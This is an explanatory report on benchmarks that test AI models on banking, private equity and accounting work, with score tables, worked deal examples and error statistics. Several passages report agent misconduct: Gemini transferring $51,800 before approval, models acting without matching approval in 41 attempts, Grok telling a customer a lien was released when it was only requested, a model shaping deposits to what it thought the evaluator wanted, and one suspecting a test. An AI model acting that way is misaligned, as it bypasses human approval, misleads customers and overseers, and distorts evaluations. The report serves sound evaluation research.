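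Models also lost points for missing unwritten conventions. Their scores improved significantly when the bankers added relevant financial knowledge and formatting guidance to the requests. The researchers conclude that more training on banking data could help. Handshake AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it supplies experts for such training, but the result also suggests that banks might get better work now by writing more detailed requests.

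### Higher scores from newer models

The Chinese company MiniMax reports a score of 76.1 on the same public tasks for its M3 model, released in June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. That is 18 points above GPT-5.4's result, but the two scores aren't comparable because MiniMax ran M3 in Claude Code and used its own earlier model M2.7 as the judge. A more lenient judge could account for part of the difference.

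Training could also account for some of it, because the tasks and rubrics are public. The original researchers ask developers not to train on them, but their own experiment shows that doing so can raise scores. When they trained Qwen 3 4B, a very small model, on 80 of the tasks, its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. Nothing indicates that MiniMax trained on the tasks. Handshake AI has kept a further set private to check for such training.

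Scores are also much higher on banking tasks from the company Mercor. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Mercor's 100-task banking test with 73.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 70.3% (*Best AI models for investment banking analysts*). On Mercor's separate test for agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 71.3% of the banking tasks at the first attempt (*Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*). *BankerToolBench* found that the banking tasks in the agent test took people about 1.4 hours on average, that only 17% required a file, and that most had fewer than three criteria. A model could therefore pass 71% of these tasks and still fail most five-hour assignments.

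### Assignments that take 27 hours

*DeepFinance*, which Julius Research published in November 2026, scores more recent models on longer work. Each of its 21 tasks takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. The tasks cover banking and private equity, in which investors buy whole companies. The model gets a request of about 240 words and a data room averaging 19 files. It must value a company, investigate its records, decide the terms of a loan or investment, or build a financial model.

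Each task has an average of 84 equally weighted criteria. They cover the output, the workflow (whether the model found and used the relevant evidence) and the judgement behind the model's assumptions. Graders can examine the model's sources and calculations as well as the finished file. Each model ran ten times per task in the harness its users would most likely choose. Unlike the team at Handshake AI, the researchers don't report how often their graders agree with independent experts.

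The table shows eight of the 22 configurations. The intervals are the researchers' 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Criteria met | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4 | $8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 46.0–63.9 | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2 | $1.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.2% | 40.2–54.8 | $0.69 |
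| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3 | $12.02 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 30.3–39.2 | $2.67 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8% | 26.1–33.5 | $0.50 |

GPT-6 Astra's assignments are more than five times as long as the five-hour tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored 58.1%, and the rubrics are different. Astra's similar score of 57.6% therefore doesn't mean that models stopped improving between April and November.

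On Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, which asks questions about company filings, Inkling 2 Small was only 0.3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, at a tiny fraction of the cost. On the investment banking assignments, it is 25 points behind. The two models used different harnesses, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a bank that chose the cheaper model because it answers research questions almost as well could be badly disappointed by its full valuations.

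#### The price for Corliss

The benchmark's tasks take people 27 hours. One is a request for advice on buying a company called Corliss before an investment committee meets "this afternoon". Declan, who is negotiating with the buyer, wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts, known as Quarrie, both go into production. The model must recommend a price and show how the shareholders would split it.

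First, the model has to decide whether profits from the new parts should count towards the company's value. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own trial, which has a 90% chance. The probability that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%. The buyer's pricing rules require at least 80%, so the profits don't count. A model that counted the shared approval twice would get 73.1% and still correctly exclude the profits, but the rubric has a criterion to catch this error.

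The buyer can save more by choosing the completion date, which the sale contract allows. One group of shareholders must receive $18.5 million in cash at completion, and the total price has to be high enough to give them that much. If the buyer waits until 1 April 2026, after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, the necessary price drops from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. Declan's structure would have an expected cost of $52.911 million, so the best recommendation is an all-cash offer with completion in April.

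In one reported acquisition task, every attempt by the leading models missed a saving of $1.25 million, which is consistent with these figures. Several attempts had found the buyer's right to choose the completion date, but they didn't connect it to the payout rules. An exam question would have asked what happens if completion moves to April, and the models could probably have worked that out.

#### Correct sums, wrong inputs

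The leading models also made correct calculations from the wrong figures. In a lending task, they correctly calculated how much a company could borrow but used the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task on drug royalties, they applied the payment limits and milestone rules properly to a forecast that left out a sales channel. Models lost points in the same way on questions about public filings, but a data room contains more versions of each number. When a finance chief and an analyst gave conflicting figures, the models made little effort to find out which was right.

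The wrong earnings figure changes the debt, which changes the interest, the cash flow and the investors' return. Each of these may have its own criterion, so the researchers warn against counting failed criteria as separate errors of reasoning. A model that scores 57.6% could have made one bad choice at the start and done sound work after that, or it could have been careless throughout. A supervisor would find the single early mistake much easier to correct.

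"Judgement" also has a fairly narrow meaning in the Corliss task. The buyer's documents supply the 80% rule, and the rubric accepts a price of $50.803 million or $50.804 million as a "justifiable alternative". Two experienced investors might disagree about the company's value by millions of dollars. The task tests whether a model can find and apply a firm's rules, which is a large part of an analyst's job, but not whether it would be a good investor.

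### How much error comes from having few tasks

If researchers had written a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the scores would have been somewhat different. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error, which measures this variation, is approximately:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of GPT-5.4's 16% pass rate on 100 tasks is √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 100) = 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the pass rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. Averaging three runs of each task barely narrows this range, because mostly the same tasks passed in each run.

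A score of 95% on the 321 questions of the Japanese licensing exams, treated as a simple proportion, has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 321) = 1.2 points, which gives an interval of about 93% to 97%. The exam score is three times as precise as the score on the banking assignments, partly because the exams have more questions and partly because scores near 100% vary less. However, the exams measure something a bank cares about less than the quality of finished work.

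#### Why four models are tied

The uncertainty is even greater with 21 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's interval extends about eight points on either side of its score, but it leads fourth-place GPT-6.1 Sol by only 3.3 points.

Because all the models did the same tasks, the difference between two models can be statistically clear even when their intervals overlap. If a hard task lowers every model's score equally, it doesn't change the gap between them. The researchers therefore compared the top models task by task, and still found no statistically clear difference.

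As a rough calculation, suppose the gap between the first- and fourth-place models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 21 tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 15 ÷ √21 = 3.3 points, the same size as the lead. To separate the two models by 1.96 standard errors, the benchmark would need (1.96 × 15 ÷ 3.3)² tasks, or about 80.

More criteria wouldn't solve the problem. The 21 tasks have about 1,760 criteria, and if these were all independent, GPT-6 Astra's score would be accurate to within 2.3 points. The published interval is more than three times as wide because criteria in the same task tend to pass or fail together, as the lending example shows. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't help much either, because they reduce the effect of luck within each task but don't show how a model would do on a different deal.

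The tie is useful for buyers to know about because GPT-6.1 Sol costs about a sixth as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, and the scores provide no solid evidence that it is worse. The benchmark can still separate models that are far apart. For example, GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at this work than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What an expert-written task costs

Test sets are small mainly because tasks are expensive to write. The bankers who worked on *BankerToolBench* spent over 57 hours on each task in the final set, including time spent on discarded drafts, which is more than eleven times as long as doing the task. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 100 tasks would have cost $570,000. Language models drafted some of the rubric criteria, and the bankers used templates for common task types, so writing everything by hand would have taken even longer.

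Longer assignments make this worse. A professional would need 569 hours to do all 21 tasks in *DeepFinance* once, not counting the time to write rubrics. The 25 financial modelling tasks in FrontierFinance (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) take more than 18 hours each on average, or over 450 hours in total. By comparison, one researcher checked all 321 Japanese exam questions in 12 hours, because examiners had already written them.

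All 210 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the 21 tasks cost about $1,400, so researchers can easily afford more attempts, though these add little precision. Adding tasks would improve precision much more, but researchers can't easily afford to do that.

### Deals that keep changing

Even a 27-hour task leaves out much of a deal. The tasks for junior bankers use only public information, mostly about US companies, while the private equity tasks use anonymized real data. Neither set includes a live, confidential deal, where emailing the wrong person could do more damage than a wrong formula.

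In the 27-hour tasks, the researchers also switched off the tool for asking the user a question, so that every run could finish without help. An analyst who found two different earnings figures would ask the finance chief about them, and one who noticed the clause about the completion date could ask a lawyer whether April was realistic. A model that guesses wrong in the benchmark might have asked the right question at work, or it might have guessed there too.

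Instructions don't change during the tasks either, although they often do in practice. Declan's latest demand for Corliss arrived the night before the meeting, and he could easily make another while the analyst is still working on it. Both benchmarks check whether a workbook is built to a professional standard, but neither tests whether the model can revise it by a deadline after the price changes.

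## Transactions and records in simulated finance systems

A payment to the wrong person is much harder to undo than an error in a workbook, which a supervisor can correct before anyone acts on it. Bank staff post payments, update loan records, obtain approvals and tell customers what has happened, often while their instructions change. To test this kind of work, researchers give a model a simulated system and check what it changed as well as what it wrote. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with each model attempting each task eight times. Even the best model succeeded in only about half of its attempts.

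### Fifty tasks in two banks

Each bank has customer and account records, transaction histories, loan agreements, policies and correspondence. The model can use tools to search these, post transactions, update records, send emails and request approvals. Thirteen tasks are about credit, eleven about paying off and servicing loans, ten about payments, eight about collateral and legal rights, four about compliance and four about trusts and dividing assets.

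Half the tasks consist of a single request. The reference solutions for these open a median of 15 documents and make 33 tool calls. In the other half, the model works with Marcus Tan, a bank manager played by another language model. Marcus can supply information, revise his instructions, and grant or refuse requests in an approval queue. The model must check that Marcus has granted a request before acting on it.

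The score for a task with Marcus is:

Score = G × (½ × share of automatic checks passed + ½ × weighted share of rubric criteria met)

G is 1 if the model met every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. A model that made a payment without approval would therefore score zero even if it did everything else correctly, whereas a banker's workbook with a critical error could still score above 90 on *BankerToolBench*. Similarly, a model fully passes a single request only if it meets every requirement.

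| Model | Full passes, single requests | Full passes, with Marcus | Tasks passed at least once (of 50) | Tasks passed all eight times (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 42.5% | 34 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 35 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 38 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 42 | 1 |

Ranking the models only by their best attempts would put Grok first and Sol last, but a bank would probably prefer Sol, which completed 13 tasks every time. The averages are less informative, since 25 tasks of each kind are too few to separate close scores. Sol's score of 55% has a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70%, and the differences on the tasks with Marcus are inconclusive.

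The same gap appears with more tasks and attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% on every attempt. Claude Opus 5 completed 48% on every attempt. One fifth of the tasks are set in an online bank, but they involve IT support for its staff, such as access to internal software, so they are weak evidence of how models handle customers' money.

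### The right total in the wrong shares

In one Bank-World task, three partners are dividing a business's assets. Ava is entitled to 40%, Ben to 35% and Cora to 25%. The business has $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners have already received, and an unpaid debt of $275 that now belongs to Ava. The debt is part of what Ava receives even though it isn't cash, so the assets to divide total $59,275.

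Each partner's cash payment is their share of that total, minus what they already have.

| Partner | Share of $59,275 | Already assigned | Correct payment | Payment if the model leaves out the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $23,710.00 | $7,275.00 | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 |
| Ben | $20,746.25 | $7,200.00 | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 |
| Cora | $14,818.75 | $4,800.00 | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 |
| Total | $59,275.00 | $19,275.00 | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 |

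Gemini paid the amounts in the last column in all eight attempts, and Grok did so in seven. Those amounts gave Ava $165 that should have gone to Ben and Cora. Claude and Sol paid everyone correctly every time.

A question about Ava's payment would have caught this error, but one about the total payment would not, because both versions pay out $40,000. An exam can therefore test this skill if its writer knows which number is likely to go wrong, while in the simulated bank, the checker compares all three accounts with the correct amounts.

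### Three minutes before the approval

A model can get every number right and still make an error, such as transferring money before it is approved. In another task, the model must work out how much a customer can withdraw from a reserve for roof repairs, get approval and transfer the money. In one of Gemini's attempts, the approver, Marcus, approved $43,650 at 9:25. Gemini then found evidence that supported $51,800 and requested approval for the larger amount. At 9:37 it saw that the new request was still pending. It transferred the $51,800 at 9:38, four minutes before Marcus approved the request.

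By the end, the customer had the right amount and the system showed an approved request for it. Only the order of events showed that Gemini had transferred the money before getting approval, so it scored zero. In another attempt, it waited for approval, transferred the same amount and got full marks.

Rupawalla checked approvals in nine tasks. Of the 255 attempts in which a model carried out an action that needed approval, 41 had no matching approval at the time. Gemini made 17 of these, Sol 13 and Claude 11. Grok had none in 67 attempts, although it was the least successful model on single requests. A bank most worried about unauthorised payments could reasonably rank the models quite differently from the table of full passes.

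The 41 cases vary in seriousness. In five of them, Sol paid off a loan with the correct amount, $33,953.34, when Marcus had approved $33,973.81. The approval was for an exact amount, so a strict supervisor would want a new approval. Most supervisors would worry much less about paying $20.47 less than approved than about sending $51,800 without permission, but both score zero.

### Which check catches which error

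A final balance, a log of events and a written message each reveal different failures.

| Failure | Check that misses it | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying partners the wrong shares | Total paid | Balance of each account |
| Transferring money before approval | Final balances and approval status | Order of events in the log |
| Correctly guessing how much a customer wants to keep | Final balances | Conversation before the payment |
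| Telling a customer that a release is complete when staff have only received the request | Balances and transactions | Message compared with the records |

The last two come from a task about the sale of a truck. A customer wants to keep some of the proceeds for payroll but hasn't specified how much. In one attempt, Grok asked for the amount, learned it was $6,000 and posted that. In another, it put the entire remaining $10,105.91 in the customer's operating account and offered to change this later. It also told the customer that the bank's claim on the truck "has been released", although it had only asked colleagues to release it.

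Grading only the decisions would have made the models look much better. They made the correct main decision in 574 of the 800 attempts at single requests (72%), but only 339 attempts (42%) were full passes. In 173 of the attempts with a correct decision, the models failed to complete the required actions.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives an example of a model deciding to act without following through. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, handled the same data problem three times. It decided to escalate the problem each time but used the tool for alerting a person only once. If the problem needed a person's attention, a test of the decision alone would count all three attempts as correct, even though two of them alerted nobody.

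Newer models also vary their actions more than their decisions. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated compliance and data-quality cases, an average of 94% to 95% of repeats ended in the most common decision for the case, but only 45% to 52% used the most common sequence of tool calls and inputs. Some of this variation is harmless, because rewording the reason for an escalation counts as a different sequence. Variation in tool calls is a good reason to inspect a case, but it doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

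### More than one correct way to post a refund

A check on the final state can also be too strict when different entries produce the same correct balance. In a task about returned goods, the bank owes a customer $8,806.98 and $6,479.31, less fees of $137.80 and $206.40. The model can subtract the fees first and post credits of $8,669.18 and $6,272.91, or post the full amounts and charge the fees separately. Either way, the customer's balance rises by $14,942.09.

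Rupawalla's checker adds up all the credits and fees and compares the result with the correct change in the balance. It therefore accepts the second method, which a checker that looked for a credit of exactly $8,669.18 would reject. It also catches the most common mistake, subtracting the fees and then charging them again. The models did this in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short.

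Models may change how they do a task to satisfy a strict checker that doesn't exist. During development of the benchmark, Gemini considered refunding a customer $204 in a single payment, but then reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one" and posted deposits of $121 and $83. Either method was acceptable, and the customer received the full amount.

### Testing the grader

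For every task, Rupawalla tested the automatic checks on a correct solution and an attempt that did nothing. All the correct solutions got full marks, and none of the empty attempts did. For the tasks with Marcus, he also made 141 altered versions of correct solutions, with changes such as a payment that was one cent off or an approval that came too late. In 120 of them, at least one new check failed. Of the rest, eight contained duplicate actions that the simulated bank blocked, seven still contained other valid evidence, and six left out actions that only the model judge assesses.

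GPT-6.1 Sol judged the parts that needed interpretation, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged them again for comparison. They agreed on 97.0% of the criteria for single requests and 96.4% for tasks with Marcus. Both were also among the models tested, although Claude's grading put Gemini slightly ahead of Claude on average score with Marcus. The software shortened the evidence in 780 of the 800 attempts with Marcus, so both judges could have made the same mistake if it cut something important.

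Agreement also doesn't prove that the answer key is right. In a task about supplier payments, all four models failed every time, and in 31 of the 32 attempts they tried to pay out $19,000. The credit limit was $40,000, but the models left out $11,313.78 that the customer had already borrowed. With that included, only $7,686.22 was available. The key's calculation makes sense, since a customer can't borrow the same money twice. Still, when models from four companies give the same wrong answer, the instructions might be unclear, and outsiders can't check because the tasks are private.

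Rupawalla, who has two years' experience building training environments for AI, reviewed the tasks himself. He used language models, including some of those tested, to help develop the tasks, and lists input from practitioners as future work. The benchmark's description of a banker's work therefore has less professional backing than the one in the investment banking assignments, which bankers wrote.

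### Accounting records with a one-minute limit

Models in *FORCE-Bench* look up records without changing them, so a written answer is the natural thing to grade. Its 251 questions fall into three families:

- 100 questions about what customers owe a company and what it owes its suppliers, using its internal accounting system
- 126 questions about the performance of public companies, using filings and market data
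- 25 requests for a business brief, a longer profile of a company

One question is how much a customer called Birch Company owed on 2 March 2026. The benchmark uses both internal and outside sources, but each family of questions relies mainly on one or the other, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a model can reconcile them.

The model has 60 seconds to answer a question or 300 seconds to write a brief, and the general-purpose systems are limited to 20 tool calls or 20 turns. These limits imitate a chat assistant, whose users expect a quick answer. A model judge, GPT-5.2, scores responses on up to eight dimensions: accuracy, citations, clarity, depth, groundedness, recency, relevance and structure. Groundedness is whether claims can be traced to material the model retrieved, and recency is whether the model used suitably current figures and dated them.

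The researchers measured accuracy only for the questions about internal records. Published financial figures such as a price-to-earnings ratio can differ between sources, so the researchers did not set a single correct answer for them. A response about a public company could therefore contain a wrong figure and still score well for clarity, relevance and structure.

| System | Overall | Overall without groundedness | Accuracy on internal records |
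|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Finance Agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The groundedness scores are unfair to the Claude models because the software did not record what those models retrieved for two of the three families. Without the groundedness scores, the Finance Agent's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from about 13 points to 9.

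Microsoft developed the benchmark and the Finance Agent together, and used the agent's results to revise the questions and rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the agent's lead. Enforcing the time limit reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy by 26 points, because the model often needed several searches to find a record. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy under the limit as 0.56 in one place and 0.27 in another, perhaps because the runs used different reasoning settings. The lower figure would put it behind Haiku, a weaker but faster model.

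Text rubrics can also penalize good answers. A response that gives Birch Company's balance correctly but doesn't link to the record loses marks for citations. That is fair if an accountant needs to verify the figure, but it means the overall score partly measures adherence to house style.

To check the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade Haiku's responses. The two judges ranked the responses almost identically on accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94. On citations for public companies, the correlation was −0.06 because both judges gave nearly every response close to full marks, so the scores differed too little to produce a meaningful ranking.

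### Four jobs with different measures of success

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines success separately for four jobs. Neither a correct balance nor a well-sourced answer would be a sensible goal for a trader.

| Job | What the model submits | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | A daily decision to buy, sell or hold a share | Return, return relative to risk, and largest loss |
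| Hedging | Opposite positions in two related shares | The same measures for the pair |
| Market insight | A weekly report and an investment rating | Rubric for the report, returns for the rating |
| Auditing | The figure in a company's filing and the figure that should be there | Both figures exactly right |

The benchmark was first released in May 2026. The October revision tests 30 combinations of model and agent harness, and a different combination came first in each job. The best report writer averaged 8.8 out of 10, but its ratings lost money on average. The best auditor got 54.7% of the 67 cases right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, running in Claude Code, had the best return relative to risk in hedging but came last in auditing.

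The hedging result may be mostly luck, because it covers only three months. Ranking by profit is also debatable. A hedge is meant to limit losses, and a good one may earn nothing, so the ranking partly tests a different skill.

### Invented customers

Most of the records in these tests are invented. Bank-World's customers are fictional, and Khatchadourian's replay cases contain no real customer or transaction data. The internal records in *FORCE-Bench* belong to a fictional company with 1,000 customers and 1,000 suppliers, though they are stored in real Microsoft accounting software. Peng and colleagues use real, public prices and filings. The private equity tasks in *DeepFinance* are unusual in using anonymised private data.

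Confidentiality is probably the main reason for inventing records. A bank's files show what its customers earn, owe and spend. A benchmark built from them would expose this information to the developers of every model tested, or to everyone if the benchmark were open. Removing names may not be enough, because exact amounts and dates can identify a transaction. Changing the amounts is also risky, since the task may depend on whether they add up.

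A live finance system would be unsuitable for testing models even if every customer agreed to it, because each attempt has to start from the same records and models make mistakes that would cost real people money. Simulation also makes grading easier, because the researcher decides what the records contain and can work out the correct result in advance.

Simulated banks are smaller and tidier than real ones. The online bank that Li and colleagues built has 151 rows of data in 20 tables, while a real one may have billions of records. Simulated colleagues can also be too easy-going. When Grok put the customer's entire $10,105.91 in the operating account, Marcus, a simulated colleague, didn't check what the customer wanted before telling it to leave the money there.

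Models sometimes detect that the setting is artificial. In a development run, one labeled an email "likely planted" and raised the possibility that the task was a trap. Rupawalla removed the obvious clues, but a model that still treats the task as a possible test may act more cautiously than it would at work, or may try to predict what the grader will reward. He leaves to later research whether the same failures occur with real records. A bank could investigate this by running similar tasks on an isolated copy of its own system, where no outsider would see customer data and no money would move.
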